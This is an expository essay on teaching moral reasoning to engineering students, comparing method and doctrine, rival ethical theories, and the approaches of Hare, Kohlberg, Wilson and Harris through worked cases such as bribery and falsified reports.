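# Teaching Moral Reasoning as a Method: Rival Ethical Theories and the Education of Engineers

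## Methods, doctrines and the three main ethical theories

Many university students, including engineers, take an ethics course without intending to study philosophy. These courses usually cover applied ethics, the study of particular practical moral questions in fields such as medicine, business or engineering. Their teachers often say that they show students how to reason about moral questions and let them reach their own conclusions. In practice, they tend to present three ethical theories: consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. An ethical theory is a systematic account of what makes acts right or wrong, or people good or bad. Philosophers disagree about which of the three is correct, so it is unclear what a student who has learned all three has learned to do.

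An ethics course can teach doctrine, a body of moral conclusions that the teacher presents as things to accept, or a method, a procedure for reaching or testing moral conclusions without fixing them in advance. For example, a lecturer who teaches engineering students that bribery is wrong is teaching doctrine. Another lecturer might teach a method by giving the students a description of a payment to a port official and showing them how to work out whether it is a bribe and whether paying it is wrong. The students would ask who gets the money, what the payer wants for it, whose interests the official has a duty to protect, and whether those people would object if they knew.

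### Directive teaching and indoctrination

Reid's teaching is also directive, meaning it aims to get students to accept a particular conclusion. Cole's might be too. Matt Ferkany, discussing the work of the philosopher of education Michael Hand, points out that a teacher can direct a moral inquiry without lecturing, by guiding the discussion until students adopt the intended answer. If Cole picked the port official because only one verdict is really possible, Cole is using a method to teach directively.

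In *Moral education in the community of inquiry*, Hand argues that whether that is a fault depends on how good the case for the conclusion is. There is decisively good reason to keep promises and not to cheat, so teachers should try to persuade pupils of this. The arguments about eating meat are inconclusive, so teachers should set out both sides without trying to persuade. Where there is decisively good reason to reject a moral standard that some people hold, teachers should help pupils see what is wrong with the arguments for it.

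Indoctrination is teaching that gets people to hold beliefs in a way that closes them to reasons against those beliefs. Philosophers dispute the definition. According to *Moral education and indoctrination* (Hand, 2018), John White defines indoctrination by the teacher's intention to prevent reflection on a belief. Hand defines it by the result. If a teacher bullies or charms a student into a belief, the student does not hold it because of evidence, so counter-evidence has little effect on it, whatever the teacher intended. Few ethics lecturers intend to stop anyone thinking, so hardly any of them indoctrinate by White's definition, but some may do so unknowingly by Hand's.

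On either definition, Reid can teach that bribery is wrong without indoctrinating anyone, by giving good reasons and taking objections seriously. But 1000-Word Philosophy's *Moral Education* (2024) warns that teaching one answer as knowledge might amount to indoctrination where people reasonably disagree. Hand agrees, arguing that when the arguments are inconclusive, a teacher who wants the class to believe one side has to add some kind of pressure. This is probably too strong for individual students, since one of them may simply find one side's argument better, but it is more plausible as a claim about what a teacher can reliably achieve with a whole class. Michelle Sowey and Grace Lockrobin, who run philosophy sessions for young people, accept that teachers can pass on moral beliefs without indoctrinating, but argue in *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry* that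 the risk remains.

### Sidgwick on methods

Cole's questions are not entirely neutral, since asking whose interests the official has a duty to protect assumes that such duties matter. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought that methods in general rest on assumptions of this kind. In *Methods of Ethics*, he defined a method of ethics as "any rational procedure by which we determine what individual human beings 'ought'" to do. He argued that a person who accepts some end as ultimate implicitly accepts as a method whatever reasoning identifies the acts that best serve it. Similarly, a doctor's advice to rise early and take hard exercise assumes that the patient wants health, and a patient who truly prefers ease and good dinners can ignore it.

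Sidgwick found three main methods in common moral thought. In egoism, people work out what will bring themselves the most happiness, and in utilitarianism, what will bring the most happiness to everyone. On the intuitional view, they follow rules such as those of justice, good faith and truthfulness without considering further consequences. Each method gives a person a starting point for reasoning about what to do. *Sidgwick on Practical Reason* (2001) interprets Sidgwick as holding that practical reason leads from a view of the good to claims about duty but cannot supply reasons for adopting that view.

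So each method comes with a principle, but people who use the same method may hold different principles. Sidgwick noticed that, given a suitable and often plausible assumption, "almost any method may be connected with almost any ultimate reason". His example was a group of moralists who believed that general happiness was the purpose of morality, and that God or Nature had given people knowledge of the rules that best promote it. They held a utilitarian principle without using a utilitarian method, because they followed the rules strictly and didn't calculate consequences. Cole's students could likewise agree on how to examine a payment while disagreeing about why that way is good.

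Sidgwick thought that ordinary people apply several methods at once in a rather confused mixture. He also took it as a basic postulate that when two methods conflict, one of them has to be modified or rejected. This is awkward for a course that teaches three methods without going on to resolve the conflicts between them.

### The three theories

Modern courses mostly drop egoism and give virtue its own heading, whereas Sidgwick treated virtue as a special form of the intuitional view.

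Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on how good its consequences are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* states that, in the act version, an act is right if and only if its total good for all minus its total bad for all is greater than that of any other act open to the agent on that occasion. Suppose an engineer can only bribe an official, which would do 10 units of good and 4 of harm, or refuse, which would do 7 of good and 2 of harm. Bribery is then right because its net good is 6 rather than 5, even though it does more harm. Utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, count only happiness or welfare as good. Rule consequentialists hold that an act is wrong if and only if it breaks a rule whose acceptance would have better consequences than the acceptance of any incompatible rule.

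The standard difficulty for act consequentialism is a case called Transplant. Five hospital patients will die without new organs, and a healthy man who has come in for routine tests is a match for all of them. A surgeon could kill him and save the five without anyone ever finding out. Act consequentialism seems to make the killing obligatory, which most people find abominable. Some consequentialists accept the verdict and distrust the intuition, arguing that human intuitions evolved for normal situations. Rule consequentialism avoids the verdict, because a rule that let surgeons do this would lead to many mistaken killings and frighten patients away from hospitals. Act consequentialists reply that it is hard to see why other surgeons' mistakes should make the act wrong when this surgeon is certain of the facts.

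Deontology is the view that duties or rights require or forbid some acts, even when breaking them would have better results. In the familiar versions that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes, this holds even if the better result is fewer acts of the same wrong kind: nobody may murder one person to prevent two murders by somebody else. Immanuel Kant derived duties from a single principle, which he stated in several ways. The universal-law formula tells people to act only on a maxim that they could at the same time will to be a universal law. A maxim is a personal policy of the form "I will do A in circumstances C to achieve E". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Moral Philosophy* follows Onora O'Neill and John Rawls in treating the formula as a procedure with four steps:

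1. State the maxim.
2. Imagine it as a law of nature that everyone follows.
3. Ask whether such a world is even conceivable.
4. Ask whether one could rationally will to act on the maxim in that world.

Suppose someone plans to borrow money on a promise they don't intend to keep. If everyone did this, nobody would take anyone's word, so there would be no promises to exploit, and the plan fails at step 3. A policy of never helping others passes step 3 but fails at step 4, which leaves a looser duty to help sometimes and to some extent. Kant's humanity formula requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. The word "merely" is important because an employer uses an engineer as a means every day, and does no wrong if the engineer has freely and reasonably agreed to the terms.

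In 1930, W. D. Ross rejected the idea that a single principle determines which acts are right. He held that people have several pro tanto duties (he called them "prima facie"), such as keeping promises and helping others. A pro tanto duty always has some weight, but other duties can outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022) summarizes his view as holding that the right act is the one that best accords with these duties taken together. Ross argued against utilitarians that one ought to keep a promise even if breaking it would produce only slightly more happiness.

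Deontologists face a problem when doing one's duty would have very bad consequences. If the duty not to lie has no exceptions, it holds even when a lie would save an innocent person from a murderer. Most deontologists prefer to allow exceptions. Many think it is wrong to kill one person to save five but permissible to kill one to save a million. Critics then ask where the line falls between five and a million, and why it falls there. Ross's theory allows for such a line but gives no formula for drawing it.

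Virtue ethics starts from good character. In Rosalind Hursthouse's version, the right act is what a virtuous person would characteristically do in the circumstances. A virtue is a settled disposition to act, think and feel well, and people acquire it by practice. Aristotle placed each virtue at a mean between two ways of going wrong, as courage lies between cowardice and rashness. Finding the mean takes practical wisdom, the learned ability to judge what a situation calls for, and cannot be done by calculation. What counts as rash for a trainee on a scaffold, for example, may be ordinary courage in a firefighter.

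Critics object that virtue ethics gives little guidance to the people who most need it. A young engineer who asks what to do about the port official does not yet know what a wise and honest engineer would do. Hursthouse replies that the names of the virtues and vices already supply rules, such as "do what is honest" and "do not do what is cruel". These rules help, but not much when honesty conflicts with kindness.

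### Which acts, why, and whether any of it is true

Three questions are easy to confuse here, and the *Moral Theory* entry gives a useful case. Malory has promised to take Chris grocery shopping. As Malory is leaving, Sam calls to say that the pipes have broken and asks Malory to come immediately. Malory goes to Sam, breaking the promise to Chris.

Most people would say that Malory did the right thing, but they may disagree about why. Some might say that the flood would have done more harm than a late shopping trip, others that the duty to help outweighed the promise, and others that a kind and sensible friend would have done the same. Whether Malory acted rightly and why are both questions in normative ethics, the study of which acts are right and what makes them so. Someone who had answered both could still wonder whether "Malory did the right thing" can be true in the way that "the pipes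 broke" is true, or whether it only expresses approval. That question belongs to metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether any of them can be true.

Student relativism is the unexamined belief that moral answers are only matters of opinion or of chosen starting point. It often begins when a student hears that philosophers disagree about what makes acts right and concludes that no act is really right or wrong. That doesn't follow. Philosophers who disagree about what makes acts right may even agree about Malory.

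An answer to the question of what makes acts right may not be a method for deciding what to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most consequentialists see their principle as a standard of rightness. The encyclopedia compares it to the laws of physics, which govern the flight of a golf ball even though golfers don't work out the forces before they swing. Someone who tried to calculate the total good before every decision would often miscalculate and do worse. Brad Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, argues that consequentialists should recommend a way of deciding that relies mostly on rules. Ethics courses commonly turn each theory into a framework, a set of questions for examining a case. This is a fairly natural use of Kant's universal-law formula, on the four-step reading, but with consequentialism it can mean teaching students a procedure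 that many consequentialists would advise them not to follow.

A practical ethics course has to help students work out which acts are right, at least in the sort of case they will meet at work, because an engineer with an invoice from the port official has to decide whether to pay it. The course also has to explain part of why those acts are right. The next payment will not look like the one from class, and students who know only that the official's case was bribery have no reason they can apply to it. A modest reason is enough, such as "The money is meant to make the official betray the people the official works for." Consequentialists, Kantians and virtue ethicists can all accept that reason, and it can guide an engineer through many new cases.

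The course does not have to settle whether moral claims can be true, just as accountants can agree on sums without deciding whether numbers exist. Sidgwick set out to write about methods without first settling the metaphysics. He observed that people who appealed to God's will still had to use one of the ordinary methods to find out what God willed, unless they relied on revelation. Hand argues that people need shared rules against things like stealing and lying to live together without constant conflict, because they are roughly equal in strength, care more for themselves and their families than for strangers, and compete for scarce goods. Hand does not claim to explain why anything gives anyone a reason to act. Cole does have to assume that some answers about the port official are better supported than others, since otherwise the method would have nothing to test, but people with very different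 views in metaethics can accept that assumption.

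## The case for teaching how to reason rather than what to conclude

Many people have defended teaching as Cole does, by giving students the port official's case and some questions to ask about it. The most influential defenders wrote between about 1960 and 1980, when schools wanted a way to teach morality without preaching, and ethics courses were spreading from philosophy departments into engineering, medicine and law. They gave three main arguments: students have to make up their own minds, reasonable people disagree about the answers, and nobody can list the answers to cases that have not come up yet. These arguments support rather different kinds of teaching.

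### Students have to make up their own minds

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare came to ethics after having to choose, as a student in the late 1930s, between pacifism and military service. He enlisted, and spent three and a half years as a prisoner of the Japanese. In a 1955 essay he asked whether a soldier can be blamed for obeying orders. As Burgess-Jackson summarizes the argument in *R. M. Hare (Richard Mervyn Hare) An Annotated Bibliography*, "My superior wants me to do this" does not imply "I ought to do this". The soldier needs a further premise, that he ought to do whatever his superior wants, and he has to decide for himself whether to accept it. A soldier who obeys has therefore still made a moral decision, and the same is true of a student who accepts a lecturer's word that bribery is wrong.

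Hare applied this to teaching in "Adolescents into Adults", first given as a lecture in 1961. According to William Hare, in *R. M. Hare 1919-2002*, R. M. Hare thought that adults cannot avoid influencing children's morals and should not want to avoid it. In his view, the influence becomes indoctrination when adults try to stop children from learning to think for themselves about moral questions. A parent can therefore teach a small child not to lie without giving any arguments, as long as the parent welcomes arguments later. This is close to White's definition because it depends on what the adult is trying to do.

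The argument shows that students need to be able to examine conclusions, but not that teachers should withhold their own. Some writers make the choice seem starker than it is. *Academic Freedom, Critical Thinking and Teaching Ethics* (2006), for example, divides ethics teaching into "moral indoctrination", which is essentially rote learning, and open-minded "moral engagement". Reid, who teaches that bribery is wrong but gives reasons and answers objections, fits neither description.

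Hare himself wanted people to have firm principles that they would not ordinarily think of breaking. In his later work he separated this intuitive level of moral thinking from a critical level, at which people work out what their principles should be and what to do when they conflict. He thought that anyone who tried to think critically all the time would fall into special pleading and self-deception. An engineer facing a deadline, for instance, can easily find reasons why a particular test doesn't matter.

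### Reasonable people disagree

An experienced junior high school teacher told the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg that she often discussed cheating with her class and always lost the argument. She believed that pupils had a right to build their own positions, and they kept concluding that cheating was all right. In *Indoctrination Versus Relativity in Value Education*, Kohlberg (1971) considers several solutions to her problem. One is to teach virtues that everyone already approves of, which American schools called "character education" in the 1920s and 1930s and Kohlberg called the "bag of virtues" approach. One pair of researchers listed honesty, service and self-control, others added loyalty and friendliness, and the list can be extended until it includes something to suit everyone.

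His main objection was that agreement on the names of virtues hides disagreement about what they apply to. What one person calls integrity, another calls stubbornness. Student protesters thought they were showing courage and altruism, but their opponents saw irresponsibility. A teacher who calls a child "uncooperative" for refusing an unreasonable request is passing on a personal opinion as if it were a virtue. Similarly, everyone wants engineers to be loyal, but an engineer who reports a fault to the regulator and a manager who wants it kept quiet may both claim to be the loyal one.

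Hare drew a similar lesson in a 1976 essay on a British curriculum project. He argued that indoctrinating everyone in a plural society with the same values would be impractical as well as immoral, so teachers should use rules of method to control the discussion and let pupils arrive at values they can defend.

This argument is strongest where people really disagree. Pritchard and Goldfarb, in *Chapter 3* of a guide for science teachers, point out that students who examine a case carefully often agree about it without any pressure from the teacher. They can easily see, for example, that it is unethical to falsify data on the safety of a heart drug. Cole therefore can't cite disagreement as a reason to treat that question as open.

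### No list of conclusions covers new cases

The British philosopher John Wilson, who worked on moral education at a research unit set up in Oxford in 1965, compared morality with science. A person is a good scientist because of how they reach and test their beliefs, whether or not a particular belief turns out to be true. Kang (1981), in *Form vs. Content in Selected Current Accounts of Moral Education*, explains that Wilson wanted the same for morality, because life produces too many unpredictable questions for anyone to learn the answers one by one. Wilson asked what a morally educated person must be able to do, and labelled the abilities with the first letters of Greek words:

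- **PHIL:** regarding other people as equals, whose interests are as important as one's own.
- **EMP:** knowing what other people feel and what their interests are.
- **GIG:** knowing the relevant facts, and having the practical know-how to deal with people.
- **DIK:** deciding what to do for the right reasons.
- **KRAT:** having the motivation to use the other abilities and to act on the decision.

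Suppose a client asks an engineer to fit a factory with sensors that, as a side effect, record what the workers say. None of the rules the engineer learned mentions this. An engineer with Wilson's abilities would find out what the sensors pick up and who can listen, realize that the workers would mind, give their objection the same weight as the client's convenience, and raise it with the client even though it is awkward. A course can easily leave out the last ability, since students can get full marks for the others and still say nothing to the client.

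However, Kang notes that someone could consider another person's interests as important as their own and still conclude, without contradicting themselves, that they have no obligation to help. Wilson meant the components to show what any moral decision requires, and they do not determine which decision to make.

The Hastings Center, an American research institute for ethics, took a similar approach for universities. In the late 1970s it brought together teachers from many disciplines, who agreed on five goals. *Goals in the Teaching of Ethics* (Callahan, 1980) is the chapter on goals in the project's main volume. As Pritchard and Goldfarb list them, ethics teaching should stimulate students' moral imagination and sense of responsibility, and help them recognize moral issues, analyze key moral concepts and principles, and deal with moral ambiguity and disagreement. The goals build on abilities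 that students are assumed to have already to some degree, and none requires students to reach a particular conclusion.

Pritchard and Goldfarb illustrate the goals with a fictional chemical engineer named Jay. Jay has preliminary data suggesting that catalyst B is best for a process, but the senior engineers still favor catalyst A and there is no time for more research. The head of the division tells Jay to write up the recommendation for A, do the math backwards, and leave out the data on B. Jay's only choices seem to be falsifying a report or disobeying. A reader of the magazine *Chemical Engineering* found another option, which was for Jay to suggest recommending A while including the data on B. If the senior engineers still prefer A after seeing all the evidence, they shouldn't need invented numbers to justify it. A student who had learned only "obey your manager" and "never falsify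 data" might not have thought of this option.

### Hare's test, step by step

Hare's method can take Jay further. It starts from two features of the word "ought". A moral judgment is prescriptive, so a person who sincerely says "I ought to do this" is committed to doing it. It is also universalizable, so the person must make the same judgment about every case like this one in the relevant respects. Jay therefore asks whether he can will that anyone in his situation do what he is about to do. This differs from asking what would happen if everyone did it, because a falsified report can be wrong even if no other engineer ever writes one.

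1. Jay describes the act without names. A junior engineer, on a manager's orders, hides inconclusive data and works out the figures backwards so that a recommendation looks better supported than it is.
2. He turns the description into a prescription: any engineer in that situation ought to do this.
3. He lists the people it affects. They include himself, the division head, the senior engineers, and the executives who will pay for the catalyst.
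4. He imagines being each of these people, with their wants instead of his own. As an executive about to spend the money, he would want to see the real figures.
5. He asks whether he can still accept the prescription, given that it would apply even if he were the executive. If he can't, he can't sincerely say that he ought to falsify the report.

The prescription can be as specific as Jay likes, as long as it names no individual. "Do not lie unless a lie is necessary to save innocent lives" is universal, but "engineers called Jay may lie" is not.

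Step 4 takes more than logic. Hare accepted that discussion alone would not teach it and said that children also need to develop their sympathetic imaginations. Step 5 can fail to settle a case, because an honest report has losers too. The division head wants a quick approval, and Jay wants to keep his job. Hare's solution was to treat everyone's preferences on equal terms and choose the prescription that satisfies them best overall. This is a form of utilitarianism, although Hare began with an account of what "ought" means.

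A person can also pass the test by accepting a terrible result. The division head might sincerely believe that engineers should deceive executives, even if he were the executive who lost money. Hare used the word "fanatics" for people who would stick to an ideal however much it harmed them. He thought real fanatics were rare, but the test provides no argument against them.

### Kohlberg's dilemma discussions

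Kohlberg's classroom method also used hard cases. In his best-known one, a man named Heinz has a dying wife and cannot afford the only drug that might save her. The druggist charges ten times what the drug cost to make and refuses to let Heinz pay later, so Heinz steals it. Kohlberg studied the reasons people gave for their verdicts and sorted those reasons into six stages.

| Stage | What makes an act right |
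|---|---|
| 1 | It avoids punishment |
| 2 | It serves one's own needs, or earns a favor in return |
| 3 | It pleases or helps others and wins their approval |
| 4 | It does one's duty, respects authority and maintains social order |
| 5 | It respects individual rights and standards that society has examined and agreed on |
| 6 | It follows universal principles of justice and respect for persons |

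In a similar story about a starving wife, many Taiwanese boys said the husband should steal food because a funeral would cost a lot. Boys in an Atayal village, where funerals were less important, said he should steal it because he needed his wife to cook for him. Kohlberg put both answers at stage 2 because both groups treated the wife's life as useful to the husband.

In the discussions, the teacher had students at stage 2 argue about a dilemma with students at stage 3, and supported and clarified the stage 3 arguments. The stage 3 students then argued with stage 4 students about a new dilemma. Kohlberg thought this worked because young people can often understand reasoning one stage above their own, and tend to prefer it when they do. He reported that 35 percent of the junior high and high school students moved up a stage in four months, compared with 5 percent in control groups. Kang describes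 a later project in which about half of 24 teachers produced gains of a quarter to half a stage. Researchers later based tests of moral reasoning on the stages, but gains on these scales count as moral improvement only if the higher stages are better. Kohlberg accepted that psychology could not establish this without moral philosophy.

### Whether a method can be neutral

Kohlberg said his approach did not impose a specific morality. Yet he treated it as common knowledge that stealing to save a life is all right, although 75 percent of American adults in a survey had said Heinz was wrong to steal. A student who finishes the course at stage 6 will have learned something close to a conclusion about Heinz.

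The top of the scale also resembles a particular ethical theory. Kohlberg's description of stage 6 names Kant's categorical imperative. Kang traces that stage's idea of justice to the liberal philosopher John Rawls, who held that people should have as much liberty as is compatible with the same liberty for others, and that inequalities should benefit everyone, including the worst off. Kohlberg called stage 5 the "official" morality of the American government. Sixteen-year-old middle-class boys in American cities used stage 5 reasoning much more than those in Mexico or Taiwan. Some boys in all three countries used it, which Kohlberg took as evidence that it was not purely American. That is fair, but it doesn't make stage 5 better than the reasoning the other boys used.

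One of Kohlberg's interviews illustrates the problem. At sixteen, a boy named Richard said killing a patient to end their pain would be wrong because life comes from God. Kohlberg scored this answer at stage 4. At twenty-four, Richard said human life has inherent value whatever anyone thinks of it, and Kohlberg scored that answer at stage 6. A theologian who still held the first view after decades of study would presumably stay at stage 4.

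The psychologist Carol Gilligan made the most famous version of this criticism in *In a Different Voice* (1982). Kohlberg had built his stages from interviews with boys, and Gilligan argued that they measured everyone against an ideal of impartial justice. Many people, and in Gilligan's interviews especially women, approach moral problems in terms of care, asking who depends on whom, who will be hurt, and how to keep relationships from breaking down. Jake, an eleven-year-old boy, treated Heinz's problem as a conflict between life and property and said Heinz should steal the drug. Amy, also eleven, worried about what would happen to the wife if Heinz went to prison, and wanted him to find another way, such as a loan or a longer talk with the druggist. Amy scored lower on Kohlberg's scale, but her answer is quite like the one Pritchard and Goldfarb praise in Jay's case, where a reader found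 a way to avoid the choice altogether.

Later researchers disputed whether women and men reason differently. The criticism doesn't depend on the answer, because a scale that gives lower scores to reasoning about care is not neutral about care, whether women or men reason that way.

Hare and Wilson face a similar difficulty. In 1960 Hare held that the meaning of moral words could not establish conclusions about what to do, but Burgess-Jackson notes that he seems to have changed his mind by 1963. Wilson put equality into his account of what counts as a moral reason. If two people in a boat have little food and one takes it all because he is stronger, or of royal blood, Wilson says that the man has explained his action but not justified it. Most modern readers will agree, but a believer in aristocracy will feel that Wilson has won only by building equality into his definition. Malikail, in *Response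 to "Moral Education and Non-Utilitarian Ideals" by John Wilson*, quotes a broader complaint, that utilitarians and Kantians "have entrenched a very narrow conception of ethical experience" and neglected the older question of how to live well.

### Values clarification, a method with almost no content

One way to make a method neutral is to remove as much of its moral content as possible. Louis Raths, Sidney Simon and their colleagues tried this with values clarification, which became very popular in American schools. The teacher never says whether a student's values are good, but encourages students to choose them freely, from alternatives, and after considering the consequences. Students are then encouraged to cherish their choice, affirm it publicly and act on it repeatedly.

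A student can follow all seven parts of this process and still cheat. Kohlberg imagined a student who, when caught, explains that his hierarchy of values differs from the teacher's and made it right for him to cheat. A teacher who applied the method consistently would have to accept this. Ryan (1989), in *Incoherence and Contradiction in the Values Clarification Movement*, adds that the method tells students to weigh consequences without giving them any way to judge which are better, or for whom. The method's handbook put the question of whether to grow one's hair longer alongside that of how to improve race relations.

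Even so, values clarification had some moral content. Its founders condemned corruption during the Vietnam War, wanted young people to reconsider drug use, and asked everyone to accept other people's positions without judging them. Ryan argues that this last demand comes close to indoctrinating students with tolerance as an absolute virtue. One supporter, whom Kohlberg quotes, admitted that teachers might have to inculcate the principle that questions about values have no single correct answer. Teaching that principle would turn student relativism into a doctrine. Wagner (1981), in *Simon, Indoctrination and Ethical Relativism*, argues that values clarification fails as moral education if it has no moral doctrine, and that it probably has one anyway.

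### Thin commitments

Defenders of teaching moral reasoning as a method can admit that the method has moral content and still deny that it is a doctrine. The British philosopher of education R. S. Peters held that impartiality, the consideration of interests, freedom and respect for persons are procedural principles. Cuypers (2014) explains that, on this view, the principles give moral thinking its form, while its more concrete content depends on the culture. People who accept all four principles can still disagree about eating meat, or about how much risk a dam may impose on a village downstream. Teaching the principles therefore leaves students far more to decide than teaching a list of verdicts would.

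This reply works well for the demand to be consistent. Almost anyone can accept that if an act is right for them, it is right for anyone in the same position. The demand does not even rule out favoritism, since an engineer can consistently hold that everyone ought to hire their own relatives. To object to this, Cole has to add that the other applicants' interests count equally. Many moral traditions accept some version of that, but egoists and believers in natural hierarchy do not, so it is a real moral commitment. The reply fails for Hare's utilitarianism and Kohlberg's stage 6, because many people who accept that everyone's interests count would reject those theories.

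A teacher therefore has to give up some neutrality to have a method that can show a student that cheating is wrong. Kang concludes that schools should also promote some good moral habits directly, which is part of the case for teaching a shared morality. Cole can keep the method without going that far, but should tell students that it assumes other people's interests matter, give reasons for the assumption, and let them argue against it. By Hand's standard, this is directive teaching, which is legitimate if the reasons are decisive. Cole's case for this assumption is much stronger than the case for everything Hare and Kohlberg built on it.

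## The case for teaching several ethical theories and applying them to cases

Students who agree with Cole that other people's interests matter can still disagree about how they matter. Some will want to add up everyone's gains and losses, while others will say that nobody may do certain things to a person, whatever the total. Most applied ethics courses therefore teach both views, usually along with virtue ethics, and ask students to apply each to cases.

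### The usual course

According to Rieder (2008), in *Ethical Theory for Engineers*, engineering ethics teachers typically sketch the three theories in a small part of the semester and then move on to case studies, which everyone finds more interesting. Philosophy departments do much the same. *Learning from the Labs* (Adkins and Gosselin, 2013) reports that most American philosophers first met ethics this way as undergraduates and later learned to teach it this way. It compares this approach unfavorably to old-fashioned laboratory classes in which students followed a recipe to get the right result.

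Theory can take up very little of a course. Davis (2009), in *The Usefulness of Moral Theory in Practical Ethics*, counts ten pages of it in *Engineering Ethics*, a textbook by the philosopher C. E. Harris with Michael Pritchard and Michael Rabins. Five pages cover utilitarianism as cost-benefit analysis, act utilitarianism and rule utilitarianism. The other five cover respect for persons, a broadly Kantian theory, in three versions: the golden rule, a test of whether an action would defeat itself if everyone did it, and a list of rights. Davis estimates that a teacher who followed the book would spend one or two hours on theory in a course of about 50 hours.

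Teachers then turn the theories into frameworks for analyzing cases. In *Case Studies method* (2021), a worksheet from the Society for Ethics Across the Curriculum (SEAC), students list their options with three pros and three cons for each, and imagine what someone they admire would say about the list. They then check every option against criteria such as respect and fairness. A teacher can replace these criteria with whatever theories the class has studied.

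Jordan, Elmore and Napper, three engineering teachers at Louisiana Tech University, had judged cases by engineering codes of conduct, but the codes had faults and did not cover everything an engineer might face. So in *Using Moral Theories to Help Engineers Make Ethical Decisions* (2003), they applied utilitarian, duty, rights and virtue theories directly. One of their cases is that of Lester Matz and John Childs, whose firm got no public contracts in Baltimore County until they began paying the county executive, Spiro Agnew. Matz charted what engineering firms could afford to kick back and settled on 5 percent. He was still paying after Agnew became vice president, and handed over $10,000 in cash in the White House basement.

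Jordan and colleagues find that every theory condemns the payments. The payments led to a scandal that hurt everyone involved, society would collapse if everyone behaved like this, rival firms lost a fair chance at the work, and the men were greedy. The first reason is weak because it depends on Matz and Childs getting caught. A utilitarian could say instead that kickbacks make public works more expensive and reward firms for paying rather than for building well. Few students need four theories to see that bribing the vice president is wrong, but another case is harder. A junior professor named Smith notices that a senior colleague has forgotten to claim some summer pay from their joint grant, and wonders whether to mention it or take the money himself. Jordan and colleagues think a utilitarian could argue for either choice.

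### Harris's two partial guides

Harris defended the use of theory in a 2009 article, "Is Moral Theory Useful in Practical Ethics?", even though he thought that none of the available theories was adequate. Milleson (2014), in *The Theory, Practice, and Future of Ethics Education in Science*, sets out his argument in detail. Harris divides moral thinking into four levels, which Milleson illustrates with a man named Mark who holds confidential information about clients:

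1. A judgment about one act: Mark should not reveal this information without his clients' permission.
2. A judgment about a class of acts: revealing such information without permission is wrong.
3. An intermediate principle, such as Ross's duty to keep promises.
4. A principle meant to cover the whole of morality, such as "maximize utility" or "respect the moral agency of individuals".

Harris wants a theory to bring many judgments under one idea or a few, to give insight into what morality is for, and to help people analyze problems. He thinks principles at the fourth level do this best. Utilitarians hold that morality exists to promote human well-being, and on the respect-for-persons view it exists to protect people's ability to act on their own choices. Each theory fails to account for part of common morality, the basic moral rules that nearly everyone already accepts. According to Harris,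 this is because common morality contains two conflicting strains, and each theory has captured one of them.

He therefore recommends using both, but only on problems that simpler principles can't settle. Students can be fairly confident of the answer if the two theories agree, and if they don't, students at least find out what kind of problem they have. Some problems, like the one facing Cole's port official, are about whether a word such as "bribe" applies. Others are conflicts between two obligations, often between general well-being and respect for individuals. Harris thinks that students who have learned to recognize this last kind can anticipate it in new cases and better understand and criticize people on the other side.

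Milleson tries the method on a case that the National Academy of Engineering offers for class discussion. Tenants sue the owners of their building over annoying but harmless defects. The owners' attorney hires a structural engineer, Duchane, who discovers faults that put the tenants in immediate danger, and the attorney tells Duchane to keep quiet. At first glance, utilitarianism favors warning the tenants, while respect for persons favors keeping the owners' confidence. But a more careful utilitarian would also count the repair bill, Duchane's career, and the damage to public trust in engineers if the truth came out later. A more careful Kantian would ask what respect Duchane owes the tenants. The two theories now disagree much less than they first seemed to, and students have noticed several things the case description leaves out.

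Gert (2011), in *The Usefulness of a Comprehensive Systematic Moral Theory*, objects that no engineering teacher would tell students to use a theory the teacher knew was inadequate. He is wrong about engineering, where students routinely calculate with ideal gases and frictionless surfaces. But engineers know roughly when the ideal gas law fails, and there is no similar agreement about when utilitarianism fails. Gert also complains that Harris relies on his own judgment throughout, taking the theories as confirmation when they agree with him and siding with the one that matches his view when they disagree with each other. This is a more serious problem for someone with a firm opinion about a case than for an undecided student.

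Davis points out that moral theorists keep revising their theories to deal with counterexamples, so that all the theories give the accepted answer in clear cases. Their agreement that Matz should not have paid Agnew therefore adds little support to that judgment. Agreement would be stronger evidence in an unusual case that none of the theorists had in mind.

### Benatar and Saunders on how theories help

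In 2007 Rob Lawlor argued that introductory courses in applied ethics should keep theories to a minimum. Benatar (2007) replied in *Moral theories may have some role in teaching applied ethics* that Lawlor had overlooked at least two things theories can do. Lawlor (2008) sets out these arguments and then answers them in *Against moral theories*.

Benatar first argues that students already rely on theories without realizing it. Suppose a student argues that abortion should be legal because a ban would drive women to dangerous backstreet abortionists. Benatar thinks that a student who has met the theories can recognize this as a consequentialist argument and know that people dispute consequentialism. The theory helps the class identify and discuss an assumption, rather than serving as a foundation for the student's conclusion. Lawlor thinks a teacher could do this just by asking whether only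 consequences matter.

Benatar also observes that students tend to have much stronger opinions about practical issues than about theories. They may be less defensive when discussing Kant than when discussing abortion, and so able to practice reasoning more calmly. This seems more useful for medical students than for engineering students, few of whom start with strong opinions about technical issues such as valve tolerances.

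Lawlor had worried that theories encourage student relativism by suggesting that the answer depends on which theory a person picks. Benatar replies that teachers can explain that a disagreement, even an unresolved one, does not make every view correct. Teachers can do this, though they may need to repeat the point to students who have just seen three theories lead to three different verdicts. In *Teaching moral theories is an option*, Benatar (2009) adds that he never claimed that students could get these benefits only from theories. A teacher could accept his modest conclusion and still choose to leave theories out.

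Rieder goes further, arguing that studying theory pushes students to make their reasons consistent and gives them something to go on when their intuitions conflict in a new situation. AAPAE's *Why should moral education involve moral philosophy*, an essay from an Australian association for applied ethics, adds the historical argument that philosophers worked out theories of natural rights long before any human rights law protected people. On this view, students who learn the theories inherit some of the moral progress that earlier people made.

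In *How to teach moral theories in applied ethics*, Saunders (2010) attributes most of the problems Lawlor describes to the order of teaching. If a course begins with theories, students naturally assume that they then only have to apply them. Saunders would begin with practical cases, or with a discussion of what a good moral theory should be able to do, and build up to a comparison of consequentialism, deontology and other theories. Cole could do this with the case of the port official. The students would say why the payment is wrong, test their reason on a second payment that harms nobody, and find that some of them care about the harm and others about the dishonesty. Cole would wait until then to tell them that philosophers have developed both ideas into theories.

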